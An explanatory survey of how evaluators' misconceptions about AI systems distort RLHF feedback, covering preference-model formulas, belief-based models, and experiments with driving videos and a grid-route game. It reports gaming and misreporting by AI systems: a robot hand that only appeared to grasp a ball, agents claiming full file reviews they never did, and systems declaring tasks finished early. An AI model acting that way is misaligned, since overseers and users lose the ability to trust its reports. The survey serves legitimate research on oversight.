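# Correcting Evaluators' Misconceptions About an AI System Before Asking for Their Judgment

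## Judgments that rest on a false picture of the system

Developers use human judgments to train AI systems, test them and decide whether to release them. The people who give these judgments are evaluators, also called labelers, annotators or overseers. They can only judge a system as they picture it, so if that picture is false, they can approve the wrong thing even when they know exactly what they want.

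In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged its attempts from video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand ended up between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators rewarded this because they were wrong about what had happened in the simulation, even though they understood what a good grasp was.

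### From a judgment to a reward

The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's ratings or comparisons of its behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the version that OpenAI and DeepMind used, and it runs as a loop:

1. The system acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
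2. An evaluator sees two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks the better one, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell".
3. A program fits a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, so that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
4. The system practises by trial and error to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

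A formula connects the choices to the scores. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of two clips, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The fitting program adjusts the scores until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose evaluators prefer a fake grasp, with the hand in front of the ball, to a visible miss nine times out of ten. The best fit then gives the fake grasp a lead of about 2.2 points. A real grasp would get the same lead from the same choices, because the formula has no term for what the evaluators believed they were seeing.

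The mistake also affects far more than the clips people saw, because evaluators in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment and the reward function scored the rest. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the system accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

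Christiano and colleagues allowed only for random human error, assuming in their fit a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. Such errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A false belief pushes the answers the same way every time, so collecting more of them from the same people will not help.

These early evaluators did receive a briefing about the system before they judged it. For the Atari video games, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to play each game for five minutes first, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about. The instructions also told them to base their decisions only on what they saw in the clip. That rule is sensible, but it would not have prevented the mistake about the robot hand, because those evaluators would have said they saw a grasp.

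### What an evaluator can be wrong about

In the robot hand example, evaluators were wrong about what the system did. Evaluators can also be wrong about what a system can do, how its surroundings respond to its actions, and how it works inside. These mistakes are worth distinguishing because each takes different evidence to correct.

Errors about what the system did matter more now than in 2017, because AI agents carry out long tasks on a computer and then write their own reports of the work. A person who judges an agent by its report can be misled much as someone watching the hand through a single camera could be. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9%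 of runs the agent left at least one file unread, even though the model could process all the files at once and reading a single line of a file counted as reading it. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% had misleading reports: 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage and 27.5% did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

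No human evaluators took part in that study (a language model classified the reports), so the figures measure how often a trusting reader would come away with a false belief, not how many readers are trusting. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of how to score customer-service agents, includes one case with human evaluators. An agent reported that it had completed both of the changes a customer wanted, and a human panel gave the interaction 5.5 out of 7, although one pending order had never been modified. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the same behavior from experience, saying that systems stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Evaluators are presumably also least able to check the work on those tasks.

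The best-known experiment on whether RLHF itself makes systems better at creating such beliefs is in dispute. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it. A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, the reviewers found no evidence for the original claim, though they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

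*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car to show how beliefs about a system's abilities affect evaluators' judgments. In one clip, the car drives straight to its destination along the edge of a cliff. In the other, it takes a longer road well away from the drop. An evaluator who assumes that the finished system will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, and would be right if it did. But if training leaves the car a little imprecise, that preference can send it over the edge. The evaluator saw both clips correctly, so a second camera would not have prevented the mistake.

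An evaluator can also misunderstand the world the system acts in. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of an evaluator who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot moving left towards the edge. The evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so they take the move for a shortcut. A learning system that knows the real layout, and assumes that the evaluator knows it too, will infer that the evaluator attaches a large reward to the left side of the grid. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) makes a related point about people who operate a machine themselves, whose actions may look clumsy but be close to the best available, given their mistaken idea of how the controls affect the world.

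Beliefs about how a system works inside are harder to check, partly because the system's own explanations are a poor guide. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model Claude. When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Researchers who traced the computation found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. An evaluator who believed Claude's explanation would probably misjudge where the model was likely to make mistakes.

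People are also poor at telling which sentences matter in the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from such texts and had the model regenerate a later sentence to see which deletions changed it. They then showed 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, four earlier sentences and asked which one the later sentence depended on. In one item, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although most readers would look for the place where the problem states the distance, which was also an option. Average accuracy over 50 questions was 29%, compared with 25% for guessing.

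### Misconceptions, missing facts and different values

Another of Levy and colleagues' results suggests that the 29% accuracy was not simply due to guessing. On the questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only about 40% of the time. On the rest of these questions, at least half of the participants had chosen the same wrong answer. A misconception is a false belief that produces systematic errors like these, rather than a gap in knowledge that people fill at random.

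A missing fact is a milder problem than a misconception. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about known limitations before they judge, such as a vehicle's unusually limited turning radius. An evaluator can add this fact to an otherwise sound picture of how vehicles move. The two problems can overlap, since someone who hasn't been told about the turning radius will probably assume an ordinary one, which is also false, though they are unlikely to be attached to that assumption. A misconception usually belongs to a larger explanation that has worked well for the person elsewhere (a hand that covers a ball on a screen is usually holding it), and one new fact may not dislodge that explanation.

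Evaluators can also disagree because their values differ, even if their picture of the system is accurate. In the Atari racing game Enduro, the normal aim is to overtake other cars, but OpenAI also trained a system to stay exactly level with them and instructed evaluators to prefer clips in which the car neither passed nor fell behind. An evaluator who preferred such clips without being instructed to would be disagreeing with the game's scoring, though they might understand the scoring perfectly well. No fact about the car or the game would show their judgment to be mistaken.

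It is often hard to tell a value from a false belief, because both can lead to the same choice. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The person may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. Evans and colleagues found that a few observed choices are often not enough to tell which explanation is right. The same ambiguity arises with the cliff road, which one evaluator prefers because they overrate the car's driving and another prefers because they understand the risk and accept it to save time.

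One test is to supply the fact and see whether the judgment changes. The person heading for noodles will turn round when they hear that the shop is closed, and the person avoiding doughnuts will keep walking. The test is useful but imperfect, because someone who sticks to a judgment after a correction may value something different or may not have believed the correction.

Only misconceptions and missing facts are open to correction, because only they concern something a person can check. A developer can show an evaluator the side view of the robot hand, the log of the file review or the vehicle's specification, and the evaluator can then see the error for themselves. The evaluator who likes cars to stay level has made no such error. A developer could still talk them out of the preference, but RLHF collects judgments to find out what people want, and if the developer changes what evaluators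 want beforehand, their judgments will mostly reflect the developer's preferences.

### Three ways to respond

The practical question is whether teaching evaluators about a system before they judge it improves their judgments and, if so, what kind of teaching works and who should do it. Teaching also needs to be compared with two alternatives.

One way to correct a false picture is to change what the evaluator sees. OpenAI did this with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to estimate depth. The change took little effort, and evaluators didn't have to be taught anything. But it solved only one specific problem, and whoever designs the view decides what evaluators will notice. As long as the view is partial, training can favour behaviour that looks better than it is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a mathematical study of evaluators who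 see only part of what happened, calls one form of this "deceptive inflation". A better view also doesn't help an evaluator who sees everything but cannot follow it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a reader who may have the full text of an attempted mathematical proof but lack the competence to tell whether it is correct.

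Lang and Forré favour the other alternative, belief modelling, which leaves the evaluator's belief as it is and allows for it when interpreting the feedback. If the developer knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, their praise is good evidence that they want the ball grasped, and training can then reward real grasps. But it is difficult to know what the evaluators believed. A developer who guesses wrong will attribute the praise to something they did not have in mind, and they may never find out.

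Teaching would mean showing the evaluators the side view and explaining that a hand in front of a ball and a hand around it look alike on camera, before asking for their verdict. The advantage is that the evaluators end up knowing what they are judging. But people can accept a correction and go on judging as they did before. A developer who wants approval also has a reason to correct only the misconceptions that count against the system, which is one way teaching can become manipulation.

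## How a false belief changes the feedback and what the system learns

Teaching evaluators can only help if their false beliefs change the feedback they give and the changed feedback makes the trained system worse. But an evaluator's false belief about a robot may be irrelevant to the clips they compare, and a system can sometimes learn the right behaviour from labels that are partly wrong. The work below uses mathematics and simulated evaluators to show what a false belief can do to a system, and experiments with people to show what it does to their feedback.

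### What evaluators are supposed to be scoring

Christiano and colleagues use a formula that predicts an evaluator's choice between clips from the total reward of each. The formula rests on the assumptions that evaluators score only what happens within each clip and that, apart from random errors, they score it at its true value.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the "partial return" and argue that people don't judge this way. In their example, two clips show a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before anything bad happens, so the standard formula predicts that evaluators will prefer it. The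 formula has similar problems with chess, where every move before the last earns the same reward, and with a lottery ticket that happens to win.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. An action's regret is V* − Q*, where V* is the return the system would get by acting perfectly from now on, and Q* is the return it would get by taking that action first and acting perfectly afterwards. The escaping car's actions have zero regret if escaping with a scrape was the best it could do. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people in a grid-based task and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. The reward functions learned with regret also led to behaviour that fitted people's interests better. Marklund and Van Roy see a sign of the same thing in the experiments by Christiano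 and colleagues, where the learned reward functions reflected rewards that had not arrived yet.

Regret accounts for the future, but only for a future in which the system acts perfectly. It also requires evaluators to recognise the best action, and Knox and colleagues accept that people will do this less reliably where they have less expertise.

### Adding the evaluator's belief to the formula

Dandekar and colleagues keep the idea that evaluators look ahead, but replace perfect behaviour with whatever the evaluator imagines the system will do. Their belief-based preference model needs a few symbols:

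- s is a state, the situation the system is in, and a is an action it takes there.
- π is a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and π_belief is the policy that the evaluator imagines the trained system will follow.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value.
- Q_belief(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect if the system takes action a in state s and follows π_belief from then on. V_belief(s) is the total to expect if it follows π_belief straight away.
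- A_belief(s, a) = Q_belief(s, a) − V_belief(s) is the advantage of the action: how much better or worse it is than what the imagined system would do on average.
- α sets how closely choices follow scores. At 0 the evaluator chooses at random, and at very high values they always choose the clip with the higher score.

The evaluator's score for a clip, S, is the sum of γ^t × A_belief(s_t, a_t) over its steps. The chance that they prefer clip 1 to clip 2 is then

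P(1 over 2) = e^(α·S(1)) / (e^(α·S(1)) + e^(α·S(2))).

This formula has the same form as the previous one but uses a different score. If the evaluator imagines a perfect system, the formula becomes the regret model.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the model with a system that can take a safe action or a risky one. Suppose the safe action is worth 0, and the risky action leads to a point where the system's next move either wins (+1) or loses (−1). An evaluator who thinks the system will lose 20% of the time expects the risky action to be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and so prefers it. If the trained system will actually lose 70% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the evaluator's label trains the system to take the wrong action. With α at 1, this evaluator picks the risky clip about 65% of the time, while an evaluator who knew the true figure would pick it about 40%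 of the time. With α at 10, the value they used in their simulations, the figures are 99.8% and 2%.

Too little confidence in the system also leads to worse results. If the evaluator expects the system to lose 70% of the time when it would lose only 20%, they prefer the safe action, and the system gives up an average gain of 0.6.

But many false beliefs do no harm here. An evaluator who puts the chance of losing at 20% when it is really 45% is badly wrong but still prefers the right action, because both figures are below the break-even point of 50%. A developer with limited time to brief evaluators should therefore start with beliefs that would reverse a judgment, even if other beliefs are further from the truth.

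### How much a false belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let δ be the size of the evaluator's error about the value of one action in one state, compared with the belief that would have produced the best system. Let J_best be the expected return of the system trained under that ideal belief, and J_δ the expected return of the system trained under the mistaken one. Then

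J_δ ≥ J_best − δ/(1 − γ).

An error of size δ can make a worse action look better only if the two actions differ by less than δ, so the system loses at most δ each time it makes the mistake. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the combined weight of all present and future steps (1 + γ + γ² + …). The limit is therefore the most a system could lose by repeating the same mistake at every step forever. In the example above, δ is 1.0, the gap between +0.6 and −0.4. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 10, but the actual loss is 0.4 because the decision comes up only once.

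The proof depends on narrow assumptions. The clips are one action long, the evaluator is wrong about a single action and makes no random errors, and training produces a system that obeys every label. The system also stores a separate choice for each state, so a label about one state has no effect on behaviour in another. This last assumption does not hold for modern AI systems, which are large neural networks that generalise from the cases they see.

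The result has two further problems. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as any belief that leads to the best labels, but the proof only works if that belief also gives the true values of the trained system's actions. For an evaluator with several false beliefs, they replace δ with the largest error, which understates the possible loss when the evaluator underrates one action and overrates another in the same state. Two errors of 0.6, for example, can reverse the order of two actions whose true values differ by 1.0. Using twice the largest error would cover this case.

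To see what happens under less tidy conditions, Dandekar and colleagues simulated a system moving around a seven-by-seven grid. It started in one corner and earned 200 points for reaching another corner on the same side. Two cliff squares lay between them, each costing 200 points, and every other move cost one point. The researchers limited the system's ability by making some of its moves random. They then simulated evaluators who believed in various levels of randomness, had them compare clips according to the belief-based formula, and trained the system on their preferences. These were the average returns:

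| Share of random moves the evaluator assumed | True share: 0 | True share: 0.1 | True share: 0.3 | True share: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result when the true share was 0, 0.3 or 0.5, as Dandekar and colleagues expected. They say overconfident evaluators got poor results at the higher noise levels because the system learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off.

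The exception is a true share of 0.1, where evaluators who wrongly assumed a perfect system got a return of 3.11 and those with the correct belief got 1.47. This doesn't look like a chance result in one cell, because assuming 0.1 did worse than assuming 0 in every column, including the three where 0.1 was closer to the truth. With a perfect system, evaluators who assumed 0.5 also got about twice the return of those who assumed 0.3, although 0.5 was further from the truth. With a true share of 0.3, the correct belief beat assuming perfection by only 0.37, and the 95% confidence intervals slightly overlap.

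Some of this may come from the training method. The shortest route around the cliffs takes eight moves and would return about 13.4 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.7. If the table uses the same discounting, even its best result is well below what a perfect system could get, so the evaluators' beliefs probably don't account for all of the differences between rows.

Underestimating the system also led to larger losses in this grid than overestimating it, although the cliff-road example suggests that overconfidence is the main danger. Evaluators who assumed half-random moves when the system was perfect lost 4.45 compared with the correct belief, while those who assumed a perfect system when half its moves were random lost 1.09. Overall, the simulation supports the view that a large error about a system's ability can lead to large losses. It gives much weaker support to the view that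 a slightly more accurate belief is always better.

### When a false belief about ability can cancel out

The harm a false belief does also depends on how the developer uses the labels. In the grid experiment, Dandekar and colleagues used contrastive preference learning, which trains the system's choices directly on the preferences, without a separate stage of trial and error. An evaluator's mistaken forecast therefore directly affects which actions the system learns to choose.

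Developers can instead treat the evaluator's scores as rewards and train the system to maximise their sum over a whole run. A theorem by Marklund and Van Roy, which extends earlier work by Knox and colleagues, implies that a false belief about the system's ability can cancel out in this case. In the example with the risky action, the evaluator expects +0.6 once the system has taken the risk. They score the outcome against that expectation, so a win gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and a loss gets −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. A system that loses 70% of the time averages −1.0 on these later scores. Adding the +0.6 for taking the risk gives −0.4, the true value.

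This works only if evaluators also judge what happens after the risk, and if there are enough comparisons to recover their scores accurately. It also covers only mistakes about what the system will do. If evaluators are wrong about how the world works, such as thinking that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, Marklund and Van Roy show that adding up their scores can still lead to the wrong behaviour. The robot will keep moving left because each such move earns a high score, and the evaluators never express the disappointment that would correct it.

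### The right belief is about a system that doesn't exist yet

In the belief-based model, evaluators' beliefs should reflect how the finished system will behave, rather than the partly trained system they are watching, because their labels shape the finished one. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief in terms of the best system that any set of labels on the given clips could produce.

An evaluator can therefore be right about the current system and still give the wrong label. Suppose the system in the earlier example loses 70% of the time today but would lose only 20% of the time after training. An evaluator who has counted its losses will score the risky action at −0.4 and prefer the safe one. The finished system could have gained 0.6 on average by taking the risk, but training on the evaluator's labels will have led it to avoid the situation.

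No one can observe the finished system in advance, and its abilities depend partly on the labels that evaluators are about to give. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that holding the ideal belief may require "oracle knowledge". If evaluators can give unlimited labels without random errors, and the system can learn any behaviour, they should assume that it will become perfect. In practice, labels are limited and systems have weaknesses that training won't remove, so someone has to forecast the finished system's abilities.

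Dandekar and colleagues suggest alternating between training and collecting feedback, and showing evaluators the latest version of the system each time. This should keep the evaluators' beliefs up to date, and the latest version will resemble the finished one more closely as training goes on. This approach helps least early in training, when the system will still change the most. A developer can describe a permanent limitation, such as a car's turning circle, with much more confidence than an ability the system hasn't acquired yet.

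### An experiment with driving videos

The simulations assume that evaluators follow the belief-based formula. Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs about a system affect real people's preferences. They recruited 259 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another group watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A control group watched no video. The researchers also asked the two video groups which skills the car still needed to learn, to make them think about its abilities.

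Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and the two clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time. One showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car did it badly, and the other showed more cautious driving. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle on a single-lane road in the first type of clip and waited behind it in the second. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve the car, so that participants would think about how it might behave in future.

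The researchers removed anyone who failed either of two attention checks, in which one car drove normally and the other hit a guardrail or ran a red light. To pass, participants had to strongly prefer the good driving and say they were extremely confident. This left 146 people, and the researchers randomly dropped eight more so that the final analysis had 46 in each group. They then averaged each person's answers, using only those the person was extremely confident about.

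People who had seen the crash video preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the chance that the person who saw the crash preferred more cautious driving was 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the opposite. Without ties, those chances would be about 65% and 35%. Dandekar and colleagues describe this as a small effect.

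Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and p = 0.847 for the safe one). The study therefore shows that two opposite videos can lead people to different judgments, but it doesn't establish whether either video changed the judgments people would have given without it, which is what a developer who plans to brief evaluators would most want to know.

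Using only highly confident answers is a significant weakness, because people reported their confidence after watching the videos. Someone who has just seen a crash may feel certain about choosing the car that waits and unsure about choosing the one that overtakes. Dropping the unsure answers would then make that person look more cautious than they were. The attention checks, which together with the balancing removed almost half of the participants, also came after the videos.

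It is also unclear whether the videos changed people's beliefs or their priorities. Watching a crash could make someone expect worse driving from this car, or it could make safety matter more to them for the next few minutes. To check what people thought of the car, Dandekar and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate their written comments. The crash group's comments were more negative. But people who have just watched the car crash will naturally write that it drives badly, so their comments are weak evidence of how they expected it to drive after training, which is the belief represented in the model.

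*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting labels suggested by an AI system, found less sign that first impressions matter. Annotators did not form a strong and lasting impression of the system's accuracy from its performance at the start of the task, possibly because they already had firm beliefs about AI that a few examples couldn't change. Their general attitudes toward AI did seem to matter. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected, although more than half of the annotators didn't answer the attitude survey. A video of a crash is far more dramatic than a few wrong labels, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest that a brief demonstration won't always change evaluators' judgments.

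### An experiment that measured the belief itself

A later experiment addresses some of these problems by measuring what people believed before they gave feedback. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them students at Arizona State University. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into any holes. The goal stayed the same throughout, but beliefs varied about how slippery the ground was.

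Participants saw a landscape of either dry grass or ice. They then received one of two messages at random. One began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and said that the edges of cliffs were completely safe. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and said that Elfie could slip if her route passed an edge. Participants never saw her make the journey, so they couldn't change their minds by watching her. Next they looked at a route along the edge and rated how likely she was to slip, from 1 to 5.

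After that they gave feedback in three games, played in random order:

- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes.
- In the correction game, they changed a planned route by dragging points on it.
- In the off-switch game, they stopped a plan by placing obstacles, which forced Elfie to find another way from that point.

Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by its closeness to two computed routes, the best one for stable ground and the best one for slippery ground. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the messages' effect on feedback passed through the belief about slipping. The indirect effect is the message's effect on the belief multiplied by the strength of the link between belief and feedback. The direct effect is the effect that remains after allowing for the measured belief. The figures below are in standard deviations, and a negative effect means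 that the "stable ground" message made people rate slipping as less likely or give less cautious feedback.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on the rated risk of slipping | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in cautious feedback for each unit of rated risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, through the belief | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
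| Direct effect that remained | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The indirect effects are the best evidence in either experiment that feedback depends on what people believe. People who thought the edge was dangerous steered Elfie away from it, even though everyone had the same goal. A standard learning method would treat their longer routes as something they wanted.

But the messages also had statistically significant direct effects, which did not pass through the measured belief. These made up a little under half of the total effect on grass and about two thirds on ice.

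One possible explanation is that participants simply gave the researchers the answers they wanted. A participant who reads a warning about cliff edges can easily guess that the researchers want routes that avoid them, and can supply such routes without forming any view about the ground. Shaheen and colleagues sensibly tried to prevent this by describing the environment instead of telling people what to do, but the warning about edges still made the desired answer fairly obvious.

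Compliance could also have inflated the indirect effect. Participants read whether Elfie might slip near an edge and then rated how likely she was to do so. Someone could repeat the message in their rating and act on it in the games without believing it, and the analysis would count this as the effect of a belief. This would matter little to a developer as long as people acted on the information reliably, and not just while the message was fresh or in tasks that closely resembled it.

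The direct effect also has a more favourable explanation. A single five-point rating is a crude measure of belief and will usually capture only part of a belief's influence, so some of the remaining effect may have come from beliefs that the rating missed. Shaheen and colleagues mention that planning a route may have felt harder in the dangerous version, which could have affected the feedback separately.

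Another limitation is that the researchers randomised the messages but could not randomise the beliefs. People who rated the edge as more dangerous may also have been more cautious in general. Measuring their understanding and behaviour before the messages reduces this problem but can't remove it.

The three types of feedback did not differ significantly in how strongly beliefs affected them. This doesn't prove they are equally vulnerable, but it gives developers little reason to expect that switching from comparisons to corrections would solve the problem. Off-switches may even help a false belief survive because, as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person can keep stopping a system before it tries the action that would have shown them it was safe.

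The experiments are good evidence that information about a system or its surroundings can change people's feedback. They do not show how much better a system would be if its evaluators had known the truth. Neither experiment trained a system on the feedback it collected, and neither compared a true belief with a false one, since the researchers invented both the car videos and the messages about the ground.

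### Why feedback alone can't separate beliefs from values

A developer cannot always identify an evaluator's false belief from their feedback, because an unusual value can produce the same labels. Suppose an evaluator rates the risky action 0.6 above the safe one. They may value a win at +1 and a loss at −1 and wrongly believe that the system will lose only 20% of the time, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Or they may know that it will lose 70% of the time and value a win at about +4.3 and a loss at −1, which also gives 0.3 × 4.3 − 0.7 ≈ 0.6. The developer should correct the first evaluator and do what the second one wants, but cannot tell from the labels which case applies.

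More labels of the same kind will not help, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which contains what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's false beliefs and reasoning errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

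Someone who always keeps Elfie away from the edge might want her to get the cookie but believe the ground is slippery. They might want nothing and act out of habit, or value each of those moves for its own sake. They could even want her to fall but always choose moves that prevent it. These explanations are silly, but they fit the behaviour exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is no more behaviour to observe.

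Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. The silly explanations are among the simplest, because a short program can construct them from the behaviour itself. Reversing both what a person wants and how they pursue it also adds very little to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. A realistic explanation has to include a lot of detail about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

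This last part of the argument is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann don't formally define a realistic explanation, and their claim about its complexity is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, which no one knows how to define precisely. But the basic point doesn't depend on any of this. Behaviour is compatible with many combinations of beliefs and values, so something other than behaviour has to rule most of them out.

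Economists face the same problem when they try to infer what people want from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain part of it by comparing how much data behaviour provides with how many unknowns there are. On a seven-by-seven grid with four possible moves per square, a full record of someone's behaviour provides 147 independent numbers, three for each square. Their beliefs about where each move leads could involve 9,604 probabilities, and their values add more unknowns.

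Extra knowledge can make it possible to infer people's beliefs from their behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could do this because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win, and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their values. Developers also assume this when they use the standard formula for learning from human feedback, but the assumption is false whenever evaluators have misconceptions.

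Another approach is to observe the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify someone's rewards, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the person acts rationally and that their beliefs about both environments are known. It therefore doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer doesn't know whether the person acts rationally or what they believe.

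Marklund and Van Roy are more optimistic about comparisons between clips, because a clip shows outcomes as well as actions. They propose that an evaluator's score for a clip combines the rewards within it with an estimate of how good the final position is. False beliefs about the future affect only the estimate. If an evaluator compares two clips that end in the same position, the estimates cancel out and the comparison depends only on what the evaluator values.

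A test of this method used two simulated evaluators who both wanted a robot to reach a corner of a grid. One of them wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. The two evaluators made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons between clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer when the clips ended in the same position.

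This result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it relies on the strong assumption that evaluators score clips in the two-part way Marklund and Van Roy describe and can see everything that matters in the clip. Someone who wrongly thinks that a robot hand has grasped a ball is mistaken about the clip itself, so comparing clips with the same ending would not remove the error. The method also fails if people judge each action by its advantage, as in the belief-based model, and are wrong about how the world works. No one can tell from the labels alone which of these descriptions of evaluators is correct.

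A wrong guess about whether an evaluator has a false belief or an unusual value may go unnoticed for a long time, because both predict the same labels until circumstances change. If Elfie's ice melts, an evaluator who feared she would slip will want her to take the short route, but one who dislikes edges won't. A system that has learned the wrong explanation will either keep taking the long route or start walking along edges against the evaluator's wishes. Developers need evidence from outside the labels to find out which explanation is right before that happens. For example, they can ask people what they expect the system to do.

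## What people get wrong about AI systems, and how to find out

Asking people what they expect a system to do is useful only if the questions cover the misconceptions they are likely to have. Researchers have collected likely misconceptions from public debate and records of real conversations, and have asked people to predict which questions a system will answer correctly. Most of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants, which learn from very large amounts of text.

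### Six misconceptions about language models

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, starts from slogans such as "stochastic parrots" and "just autocomplete". Many of these began as limited points about one feature of LLMs and turned into naive theories when people used them to explain everything an LLM does. Lin diagnoses the resulting mistakes with four distinctions:

- Training objective and deployed system. The first stage of an LLM's training, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The product people use usually has further training, and may have tools such as web search.
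- Distribution and sample. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. The text on the screen is one selection from these probabilities, and the developer's settings affect which one.
- Three kinds of memory. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, hold a compressed trace of the training data. The context holds the current conversation and any documents added to it. The product may also keep logs or user profiles outside the model and copy parts of them into later conversations.
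- Competence and agency. Doing a task well is different from having beliefs, desires or intentions.

Each misconception contains some truth but ignores at least one of these distinctions:

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token | A deployed system can do far more than this suggests |
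| LLMs give the average of the internet | They learn which text is probable | Bland answers mostly come from the developer's choices |
| LLMs just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most of their output recombines patterns from many sources |
| LLMs remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | The product may store information elsewhere and reuse it |
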